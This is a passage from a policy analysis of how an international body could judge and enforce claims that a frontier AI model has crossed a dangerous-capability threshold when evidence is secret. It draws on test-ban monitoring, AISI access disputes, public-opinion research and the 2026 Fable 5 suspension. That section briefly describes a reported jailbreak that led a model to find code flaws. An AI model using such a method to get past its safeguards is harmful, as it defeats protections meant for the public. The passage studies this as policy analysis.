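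Suppose State C has no frontier developer and only a small intelligence service, but has a vote on State A's charge against State B.

### Relying on a stronger state

C could rely on A's intelligence. Baker and colleagues list one advantage of national intelligence as being that a state may be able to gather it without anyone else's cooperation, but only a state with strong agencies can do that against a frontier developer. C would get warnings it could not have produced itself, and they might well be right. In early 2022, some governments doubted American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine, and the warnings proved correct.

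But A would decide which companies to watch, which reports to share and when. Suppose ten models have crossed the trigger, five from A's companies and five from B's. If A detects and reports 60 percent of B's and says nothing about its own, C hears of three dangerous models, all from B. Every report is true, but C might vote for a halt that leaves A's companies with five dangerous models and no competition. A could also hold back a true report until its own companies had caught up.

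State C, which cannot check the evidence itself, could ask state B for intelligence about state A, and B would probably be glad to supply it. This works only while A and B are willing to accuse each other, and they might agree to keep quiet during trade talks. C may also hesitate to vote against A if it depends on A for warnings about terrorism. An agreement could reduce the bias in this evidence by requiring A and B to report their own companies' test results on the same schedule as their accusations against others.

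### Britain's loss of early access

Britain is much better placed than C. It is a close American ally with capable intelligence agencies, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* describes its AI Security Institute (AISI) as the best-funded government-backed body of its kind. But the leading models come from American companies (Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to one of them). In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

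On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until American tests were complete (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, and a British official later confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it had the same policy for every new frontier model. This is a sensible precaution for a model that can find flaws in government networks, but it means that Britain has to wait while the United States decides how dangerous the model is.

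Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that the company was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as soon as possible. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the loss of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mythos 5.1 was therefore the only model AISI was confirmed to have lost, though it was one of the most powerful.

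The White House restored UK access to new AI models after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 since earlier in September.

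Narayan said in October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). He did not name the others, and the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provided clearer evidence on 1 December. AISI had tested OpenAI's newest model, with its cyber safeguards switched off, on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the model solved the test in 5 hours 18 minutes for about $50 and that, according to OpenAI, AISI had used a pre-release version. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for months.

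Britain therefore regained something valuable but could lose it again. Narayan himself said that anyone relying on "someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. The extra £120 million that the government promised AISI in October (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) will pay for more testing but cannot guarantee access. Parliament could make early access a condition of selling models in Britain, but a company might accept a delay in British sales to avoid angering its own government. C would have even less influence than Britain. An agreement that requires developers to give access should therefore also set a maximum length for any delay.

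### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for a monitoring network of 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but its organisation in Vienna already runs most of the network. Of the planned stations, 170 measure vibrations in the ground, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also check for radioactive gases.

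The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which makes the raw recordings and its own analysis available to every member. The treaty leaves the members, not the centre, to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, so a government that distrusts the analysis can give the recordings to its own seismologists.

When North Korea tested a nuclear device on 12 February 2013, 94 of the network's seismic stations detected it. Members received the first estimates of its time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. Vibrations show that an explosion happened but can't prove that it was nuclear. Fifty-five days after the test, a station in Japan detected radioactive xenon, which supported North Korea's claim. The network had found no such gas after North Korea's 2009 test.

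A member still needs people who can interpret the recordings, so the organisation offers training and software. A host country can also switch off its stations. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile range, several Russian stations that monitor radioactivity stopped sending data. A Russian official responded to criticism by saying that sending data was voluntary. Stations that measure vibrations and sound had recorded the explosion. AISI had no comparable second source when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

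| Question | Seismic recording | Test of a model's dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| How do other states get the evidence? | The waves reach stations in many countries | Someone has to give them access to the model |
| How can the suspect interfere? | By closing its own stations | By refusing access or supplying a weaker model |
| What could a reader misuse? | Very little | Working instructions, and ways around safeguards |
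| What does sharing the evidence cost? | Almost nothing, since the method is public | Developers can train models on the tasks |
| How much do the testers' choices matter? | Less, because stations record continuously | A great deal, from the instructions to the number of attempts |

Governments can check some evidence about AI themselves, much as they can check a seismic recording. Any government with enough computing power can test a model whose weights the developer has published, and it can buy satellite photographs of a data centre. But a halt is less useful once the weights are published, because anyone may already have a copy.

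### Pooled testing and second tests

States could pool their testing staff. Since December 2025 AISI has coordinated a network of ten government testing bodies, whose members include Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). China is not a member. Several national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so they can run the same test and compare results.

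This network shares methods and skills, but its members still need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. If they all received the same weakened version, they could all reach the same wrong answer. An agreement could create a pooled institute with its own right of access. C could then send two specialists there instead of building a national institute, and would hear about a test from its own people.

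C could also have the right to commission a second test from a laboratory it chooses from a list the finding body has approved. Suppose one government fully trusts A's honesty and, after A's report, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that B's model has crossed the trigger. C suspects that A sometimes makes accusations regardless of the facts, so it puts the chance at 21 percent. The two governments then commission a test, independent of A's, that would detect the ability in 80 percent of models over the trigger and wrongly report it in 5 percent of those under it.

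| Government's view of A | After A's report | If the second test finds the ability | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts A | 40% | 91% | 12% |
| Suspects A | 21% | 81% | 5% |

Either result would bring the two governments closer together without either changing its opinion of A. Running the test is a better use of time than arguing about A's honesty. B's allies could abuse the right to request tests by asking for one after another while B's company kept training, so the agreement should allow only one request per case and set a deadline for the result.

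### Shared scientific reports

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. According to UN News (2026), its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity, and its role is scientific rather than regulatory. Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that institutions able to assess AI capabilities independently "remain embryonic". UN News also notes that companies do many of the safety assessments of their own technology, so some of the panel's evidence may come from the developers that a finding body would investigate.

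The panel could still give governments a common starting probability. If it reported that 20 percent of models like B's had reached the trigger, C could start from 20 percent instead of the 10 percent assumed in the earlier examples. An honest report from A with a likelihood ratio of 6 would then raise the probability to 60 percent instead of 40. All governments could see where the starting probability came from, even if they disagreed about A's report.

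The panel's reporting speed is a problem. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the next annual report is due in time for a meeting in May 2027, though the panel also plans shorter briefs on fast-moving issues. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups report every six months, issue extra reports on timely topics, and publish drafts early. More frequent reports would keep the starting figure up to date, but they would not show C whether B's particular model had crossed the trigger.

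The International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025, is a separate effort. According to the British government's page on the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, it has an advisory panel from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and its procedures say it should acknowledge where and why experts disagree. Those acknowledgements would help C see which parts of A's case rest on disputed science. But the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, and both rely heavily on the same published research, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated groups.

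### Votes from outside the supplier's bloc

Voting rules could stop A and its allies from making a finding on their own. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement, to guard against abuse of the verification system. The test-ban treaty applies this idea to on-site inspections, which will need 30 votes from a 51-member council once the treaty is in force. The council's seats are divided among six regions, and the three with the most seats have 29 in total, so an inspection will need support from at least four regions.

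Regions are a rough substitute for political blocs, because A may have allies in all of them. An AI agreement could instead require a majority of the voting members that are allied with neither A nor B. It should leave abstentions out of the count, since otherwise a cautious state's abstention would in effect be a vote for B.

C's vote adds little if C has learned nothing for itself. A might win it with aid, or B with a trade deal, and the result would then reflect their influence more than the model's capability. The rule would work better if the unallied members could first send a few cleared examiners to read the evidence. That would also partly address the complaint that Russia and Iran made at the IAEA.

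### The risk of leaks

A would reply that every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that testing whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involves sensitive security information, which a rival could obtain through joint work. If each reader adds a 2 percent risk of a leak, as assumed earlier for cleared panels, giving the evidence to one person from each of 190 countries would make at least one leak about 98 percent likely. With three examiners from unallied countries, the risk would be about 6 percent. The risk of leaks is therefore a strong argument against sending raw data to everyone, as the test-ban network does, but a weak one against admitting a few outsiders.

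States can also agree to collect evidence that is safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly unarmed aircraft with standardised sensors over one another's territory. The observed country can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Because the treaty limits how much detail the cameras can record, members can get copies of the images from one another's flights. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021, so agreed limits don't guarantee lasting cooperation.

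For AI, the equivalent would be a standard set of harmless stand-in tasks. Every member could see the tasks and the results, while a few examiners ran the dangerous version. Such a test would need verification methods and shared protocols, two areas that Bucknall and colleagues think may be especially suitable for cooperation between rivals.

A would have a better case for delay if a test had exposed flaws in its own networks. It could ask for time to fix them before anyone else received the model, as the White House did in September. A limit of 30 days would cover many urgent repairs, and A could ask the finding body for more time if it showed the examiners what it still had to fix. If those examiners were allowed to see evidence about B's company, the risk of leaks would not justify refusing them the same kind of evidence about A's.

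## What undisclosed evidence costs in acceptance and compliance

Even if neutral examiners find State A's evidence convincing, most governments and nearly all citizens will never see it. They still have to decide whether to accept the finding body's authority and whether to do what it asks.

### Accepting a finding and obeying it

An international body has legitimacy if others think it has the right to decide, and compliance if they do what it decides. A company may obey an order it considers unjust, and a government may accept a court's authority but ignore an inconvenient ruling. *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?* (Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk, 2024) explains that threats and payments can also produce compliance, but many scholars consider legitimacy a cheaper and more effective way to get it.

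Psychological research gives three reasons why people obey decisions made by fair procedures. Such procedures give people a say, treat them as respected members of a group, and help them judge whether to trust the decision-makers when they are unsure about the decision itself. Secret evidence could weaken all three. State B can't respond to evidence it can't read, State C may feel like a junior member when other countries' experts see the file, and neither can see how the finding body reasons.

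Secrecy could lower compliance even if B knows the finding is true, because B's decision also depends on what other countries will do. Suppose halting would cost B 100 units, and each of ten trading partners could impose sanctions that cost B 15. If all ten did so, defiance would cost B 150, and halting would be cheaper. If only six believed the finding strongly enough to act, defiance would cost 90, and B would keep training.

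Tokhi and colleagues asked more than 900 officials at 35 international organisations which features of an organisation would make states comply with its rules. The officials expected more compliance when decision-making was fair, meaning open to all members rather than to the public, and when the organisation could impose material penalties instead of only damaging a state's reputation. More intrusive monitoring and the use of outside experts made no clear difference by themselves to the compliance officials expected. The survey measured expectations, not what states did, but it suggests that better inspectors alone would not make states obey a halt.

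### Survey experiments on secrecy

Researchers have measured how secrecy affects public opinion in related settings, though none of the experiments described here concerned AI or an international ruling based on secret evidence.

Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, surveyed 2,575 people in Germany in July 2017. Each person read about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia, on either trade or the environment. Some read that the negotiators had published every proposal online immediately, some read that the public had no information until the talks were over, and some read nothing about openness. The agreement was otherwise the same. On average, secrecy lowered the chance of a favourable opinion by about 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 12 to 20.

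People who read about secret talks could still read the final agreement, but a body that issues findings on AI capability might have to keep its evidence secret permanently, which could make the loss of approval larger. But people may accept secrecy about weapons more readily than secrecy about trade.

In *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick tested how secrecy affects public approval of US interventions in foreign conflicts. She ran three experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. In the imaginary scenarios, the government either told the public about the operation or kept it completely secret. Participants rated their approval on a seven-point scale, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

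| Experiment | Effect of secrecy before people knew the outcome | Effect of secrecy afterwards | Effect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and weapons, or a small force | −0.60 | −0.16 | +1.20 |
| Small force, sometimes despite strong public opposition | −0.57 | −0.29 | +1.21 |
| Secrecy that experts said gave no advantage | −0.89 | −0.55 | +1.19 |

Secrecy lowered approval, but success affected it far more. This is less encouraging for a finding body than for a government that has won a war. If a halt succeeds, nobody makes the pathogen, and the public sees a costly order followed by no disaster. The public would see the same thing if the finding had been wrong.

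Secrecy reduced approval most when experts had said it was unnecessary. This comparison is between separate groups of respondents, so it is only suggestive, but it is a reason for the finding body to explain why it is withholding evidence. A specific explanation, such as "the transcript contains laboratory steps", is better than "national security".

When the public cannot examine the evidence, it can judge only the accuser. For *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (2025), Chaudoin and Lim surveyed 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. Some read that the United States had accused Russia of war crimes in Ukraine, some read the same accusation from the International Criminal Court (ICC), and others read neither. Overall, the American accusation made people less likely to believe that Russia was guilty and less willing to support sanctions.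 The ICC's accusation generally moved opinion the other way, but often by too little to rule out chance. The American accusation also lowered trust in the United States, while the ICC's raised trust in the court.

An accusation can reasonably make a listener less likely to believe the charge if she thinks the accuser targets the wrong countries. Suppose someone in C believes that A would accuse 20 percent of companies over the trigger but 40 percent of those under it, because A attacks successful rivals and protects dangerous friends. If she starts with a 10 percent probability that B's model has crossed the trigger, A's accusation should lower it to about 5 percent. The same accusation from a body she trusts would raise it. A finding body can therefore reduce the harm done by secrecy if it announces conclusions in its own name and people don't see it as A's spokesman.

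Some research suggests that partial secrecy can even help a government. Drawing on two survey experiments, *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues that unnamed officials who reveal selected secrets can increase support for military force by leading people to expect success. This should give a finding body little reassurance, because an anonymous briefing can be just as persuasive when it is false.

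Better procedures may also do little for people who have already chosen a side. Dellmuth (2019), in *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations*, reports experiments in four countries showing that reforms could increase trust in international organisations generally. But trust in climate institutions depended on people's political beliefs, not on how the institutions worked. If AI becomes as divisive as climate change, the finding body could publish a great deal and still persuade few of its opponents.

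All of this concerns public opinion or officials' expectations. A government can ignore its voters and may have its own intelligence, so cases in which courts and parliaments had to act on undisclosed evidence are a better guide to compliance.

### The Kadi judgments

In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of Osama bin Laden and al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets two days later, and nobody told him what the evidence was.

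In September 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU's asset freeze as it applied to Kadi. The judges held that EU courts had to review EU measures fully, even those that carried out a UN decision, though they did not claim a power to overrule the Security Council. Since the EU had given Kadi none of the evidence against him, he could not defend himself and the judges could not check whether the freeze was justified. They left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

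The European Commission then got a summary of reasons from the sanctions committee, sent it to Kadi, considered his reply and listed him again. A lower EU court annulled the second listing in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in July 2013. It found most of the reasons specific enough for Kadi to answer, but he had denied them and the EU institutions produced no evidence to support them. The judges also said the authorities could not cite secrecy to withhold evidence from the court, which could decide for itself how much Kadi should see.

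The final judgment made little practical difference to Kadi, because the UN had taken him off its list in October 2012, after a review by its Ombudsperson, and the EU had followed. His assets in Europe had stayed frozen for eleven years, so the EU complied with the listing even while its courts were rejecting the basis for it.

The Kadi case threatened compliance more than it reduced it. After 2008, European governments could see that they might one day have to break either EU law or their duties to the UN, and that risk gave the Security Council a strong reason to improve its procedure. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because Kadi also had no independent body to hear his case. A body that issues findings on AI capability and holds good closed hearings would therefore be in a stronger position than the sanctions committee was.

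An order to halt training would also have to be enforced under national law. B's government, or the government of a country where B's company rents a data centre, would have to order the company to stop, and the company could sue. If the finding body had sent that government only a one-page conclusion, its lawyers would have no evidence to show the judge. The agreement should therefore let national judges, or people they appoint, inspect the evidence under the finding body's rules. A would dislike this because each additional court that handles the evidence could expose A's source.

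### Iraq and Britain's vote on Syria

On 21 August 2013 a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee concluded that Syrian government forces were highly likely to be responsible. The British government published that conclusion and a short explanation, but kept the underlying intelligence secret. On 29 August the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a motion supporting military action in principle.

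The prime minister, David Cameron, had tried to deal with doubts about Iraq before the vote. ABC 17 News' *The West is a player in the Ukraine information war* quotes him as saying that the well of public opinion "was well and truly poisoned by the Iraq episode". Britain had gone to war in 2003, under a prime minister from another party, over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, and Cameron was still trying to overcome the distrust ten years later.

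But there are other explanations for the result. Polls showed that most of the public opposed air strikes, and people can oppose a war even if they believe every claim about the enemy. Some members of parliament doubted that the strikes would achieve anything. The opposition wanted to wait for UN inspectors, who were still in Damascus. In September the inspectors confirmed that the attackers had used sarin, but they had no mandate to say who the attackers were. The government had also called parliament back from its summer break at short notice, and some ministers missed the vote. Any of these could have been decisive, because the result would have been reversed if seven members had changed sides.

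In September 2014 the Commons approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq by 524 to 43, which offers a rough comparison with the 2013 vote. The group had published videos of its own killings, so nobody had to trust secret intelligence about what it was doing. That fits the view that distrust of intelligence mattered in 2013. However, Iraq's government had asked for help in 2014, which made the legal and political case much easier. The earlier claims about Iraq's weapons probably lost Cameron some votes in 2013, but nobody can say how many.

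A false claim can make it harder to win support for a true one years later. A body that relied on secret evidence and got its first finding wrong could face this problem even after it had new members and better methods.

Governments have since released more of their intelligence, but often without evidence that outsiders can check. Just Security's *Ukraine and the New Politics of Faux Transparency* disputes President Biden's claim to have been transparent about Russia's plans in 2022, because officials offered no evidence for their claims about Russian plots to create a pretext for war. When a government releases only its conclusions, people learn what it believes but still have to decide whether to trust it.

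### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two AI models without publishing its evidence. The action was domestic, but it is the closest case so far to a capability finding with immediate consequences.

Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking, on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company switched both models off for every customer that day, which it said was necessary to comply.

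Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter but described it slightly differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick had cited a risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries deploying the models. Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both reports can be right, because the letter could name a type of danger without giving evidence that it existed.

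Anthropic believed the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow one, essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known flaws. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the problem, but it also had to guess which report it was answering, much as B would if the finding body gave it a vague gist.

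The report came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also hosts its models. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. An investor has little reason to invent a problem that would hurt its investment, which makes the report more credible, but Amazon also develops competing AI models. Anyone judging the report would want to know about both interests, but the letter identified no source.

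The government's public explanation came from an unnamed senior administration official. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported on 14 June that the official blamed the company's response to concerns about Fable 5, saying its "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

The official blamed the company's behaviour, while the letter cited foreign military intelligence and Anthropic pointed to a jailbreak. These explanations are compatible. Officials could have learned of the jailbreak, feared that foreign agencies would use it, and lost patience when Anthropic said it was minor. They may also have had intelligence they did not share. But each explanation would require a different response, and Anthropic could not be sure which response would get its models back.

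By 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials reversed their position within days without publicly explaining what had changed.

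Observers had other reasons for distrust besides secrecy. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Some observers would probably have suspected revenge even if Lutnick had published the jailbreak. Export control experts also questioned the legal basis, because customers use these models remotely and the regulations do not cover remote access. One expert said the department had never used this power before.

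On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department first reviewed the national security concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for and fix security problems, tell the government about malicious use, and contribute to standards for later models.

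Without the evidence, outsiders can't tell from the outcome whether the original concern was sound. Anthropic may have fixed a real problem, or officials may have found that there wasn't much of one and accepted some promises as a way out. The case therefore gives outsiders little help in deciding whether to trust the government's next secret finding.

### Why a state might not obey

The government got full compliance with its order but lost considerable legitimacy. Anthropic complied within hours while rejecting the grounds for the order. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

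It could do so because Anthropic had little choice. Lutnick's letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", and the company's staff and headquarters were under the jurisdiction of American courts. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public, at a valuation above $900 billion, so a long fight with its own government could have been ruinous. The company could also expect a quick negotiation, and its technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. The sales it lost were small compared with what it stood to lose by refusing.

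A finding body could not arrest B's ministers or close a data centre in B's territory. B could keep training while its lawyers argued, move the work to a secret site or leave the agreement. A permanent halt could cost B much more than 18 days of sales, especially if B thought that A's companies were still training similar models. B's leaders might fear looking weak at home if they gave in to an accusation they could not examine. If the evidence was false, complying would reward A for making it up.

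B might still comply if defiance meant losing access to advanced chips or important export markets. The finding body would then depend on the countries that control that access. Some of them, like C, would have to decide whether to impose sanctions without having seen the evidence, and they would lose money if they did impose them. An American company's obedience to its own government is therefore poor evidence that a state would obey a secret finding.

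### When publication does more harm

Publishing the evidence could also make a halt harder to achieve by spreading the dangerous ability. If A released a method for getting laboratory instructions from B's model, people could try it on other models. B could then argue that a halt would hurt its company without protecting anyone, because the ability was no longer rare. Switching the model off before publishing reduces the danger. While Fable 5 was offline, for example, a published jailbreak could not have worked on it, though it might have worked on other models.

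Publicity can also make it humiliating to back down. Taiwan ended a suspected nuclear weapons effort in 1988 under pressure that was private at first. Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute and an informant for the CIA, left for the United States that January. American officials then demanded that Taiwan stop the work, and it shut down its largest research reactor. Newspapers did not report the story until March, so Taiwan's leaders could give way without first denying everything in public. But they also depended on the United States for their defence, and B would not depend on A in this way if the two were rivals.

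Private pressure over Pasechnik's evidence did not end the Soviet biological weapons programme, and governments that had not heard the accusation could not add to that pressure.

Openness can also discourage dissent among the people making a decision. Juhl and Hilpert cite research which found that members of the committee that sets American interest rates expressed less dissent after its meetings became more transparent. Members of a finding body might similarly hide their doubts about A's evidence if they expected their governments to read every word. This is a reason to keep their discussions private, but not to hide the evidence from the governments that have to act on it.

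In the earlier example, B would lose 100 units by halting and 90 from six countries' sanctions if it refused. Suppose publishing the evidence would persuade three more countries to impose sanctions, raising the loss from refusing to 135. If the public accusation also added 50 units of political damage to backing down, B's leaders would lose 150 by halting, so they would still refuse. If A instead showed the evidence privately to those three governments, B would lose 135 by refusing and only 100 by halting, so it would have a reason to stop. But the nine governments would have to justify their sanctions to their own voters and companies without publishing the evidence, and a single leak could cause the humiliation that secrecy was meant to prevent.

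## Disclosure after the decision

Governments that had seen State A's evidence in private could defend sanctions more easily at home if they could tell voters when the evidence would become public. Disclosure after the decision can expose a mistake while there is still time to end a halt, though it can't give State B a better hearing or recover the losses its company has already suffered. The prospect of disclosure also gives A a reason not to exaggerate, which makes its claim more credible when A makes it.

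### The blacklisting of Anthropic

In a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, a court's review corrected a decision after it was made. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and the government had to give the court the record behind the decision. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim".

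Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the designation on 27 August, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. The government had argued that Anthropic could keep backdoor access to models in national security systems, but she found it had none. She also noted that only days before Hegseth called the company a risk, he had proposed forcing it to supply its technology.

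This final ruling came six months after the first designation. The court could make it because it had the power to demand the file and to cancel the decision. Whoever reviews a capability finding would need the same two powers, or at least the power to send the case back, with a deadline, to the body that made the finding.

### Why the promise must bind from the start

Suppose A's leaders would gain 30 units from a false accusation and lose 100 if a review exposed it while they were still in office. The review has a 50 percent chance of exposing it, and the leaders have a 20 percent chance of losing office each year. On average, they would lose about 45 units if the review came after six months and 32 if it came after two years, both more than the 30 they would gain. If it came after 13 years, they would lose about 3 on average, because they would almost certainly have left office.

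If this deterrent works, other states benefit before anyone opens the file. In the earlier example, an accusation from a state with a 20 percent chance of accusing B regardless of the facts could raise the probability that the trigger was crossed only from 10 to 21 percent. If the prospect of a prompt review cut that chance to 5 percent, the same accusation would raise the probability to 32 percent. State C could reasonably give A's report more weight without seeing any more of it.

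None of this follows if A can decide later whether to open the file. A dishonest government would then promise to open it as readily as an honest one, so C would learn nothing from the promise.

The records may not even survive. In April 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires the White House to preserve its records, was unconstitutional. A judge ruled in May that the White House still had to obey it, as Bloomberg Government's *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) reports. In November another judge ordered the Pentagon to keep its records of discussions about a programme called Project Meridian, although its lawyers had already promised to. She said the Pentagon was asking for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities 'Have Been Entirely Opaque,' Judge Says*. A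 finding body should have its own copy of the evidence before it decides, or at least a way to prove later that someone has changed or removed any of it.

### The Iraq inquiries

Four large inquiries examined the intelligence behind the invasion of Iraq, which began on 20 March 2003.

| Inquiry | Delay after the invasion | Main conclusion | What it could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler review (Britain), July 2004 | 16 months | The government's published case had left out important warnings about weak intelligence | How British agencies check sources and present judgements |
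| Iraq Survey Group, October 2004 | 18 months | Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons, though Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild the ability to make them | The search for weapons; votes in that year's American election |
| Robb-Silberman commission (United States), March 2005 | 2 years | American agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons | How American agencies collect and analyse intelligence |
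| Chilcot inquiry (Britain), July 2016 | 13 years | Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options | Guidance for later wars; reputations |

None of them could undo the invasion. The Iraq Survey Group could settle whether the weapons existed because its American-led teams could search an occupied country and question captured officials. A reviewer of an AI finding would have far less access. But a halt to training is easier to reverse than a war, so a report after 16 months could still let B's company resume, though its competitors would have moved ahead.

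In Britain, Lord Butler's committee worked in private and finished in just over five months, while Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which had a much wider remit, took seven years. Chilcot's team could read Tony Blair's notes to George W. Bush but needed the government's agreement to publish from them, and the terms were not settled until 2014. Letting people answer criticisms of them before publication also took time. That was fair, but an agreement on AI should set a time limit for such replies.

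An inquiry's remit also limits what it can establish. The Robb-Silberman commission could examine why the analysts were wrong, but it had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence, so it could not determine whether officials had overstated what the analysts told them. Its deadline also fell after the 2004 election. A reviewer of A's case should be able to compare the original reports with what A's ministers said in public.

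The inquiries provide little evidence that exposure deters anyone. Bush and Blair both won re-election after the first reports appeared. John Scarlett, who had chaired the committee responsible for Britain's published dossier, was about to become head of MI6, and Butler's report expressed the hope that he would not withdraw. The loss of 100 units in the example above may therefore be far too high. The agreement could add its own penalty, such as barring a state that knowingly submitted false evidence from relying on closed material for several years.

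### Files opened after decades

An American executive order of 2009 normally limits secrecy to 25 years for records of lasting historical value. Agencies can keep some records closed for longer, including those that would identify a human source or help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Evidence about B's model could fall under both of these exceptions. Britain now transfers most of its government records to the National Archives after 20 years, also with exceptions.

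In August 1964 the US Congress authorised military force in Southeast Asia after reports that North Vietnam had twice attacked American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. A historian at the National Security Agency later concluded that the second attack had not happened and that the agency had misrepresented its own intercepts. The agency released his study in 2005, 41 years after the vote and 30 years after the war ended, when it could correct only the historical record.

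Disclosure decades later still lets historians compare what an institution claimed with what it knew, and find patterns across many cases. But AI models may be obsolete within a few years, so a finding body that relied on routine declassification would offer B almost nothing.

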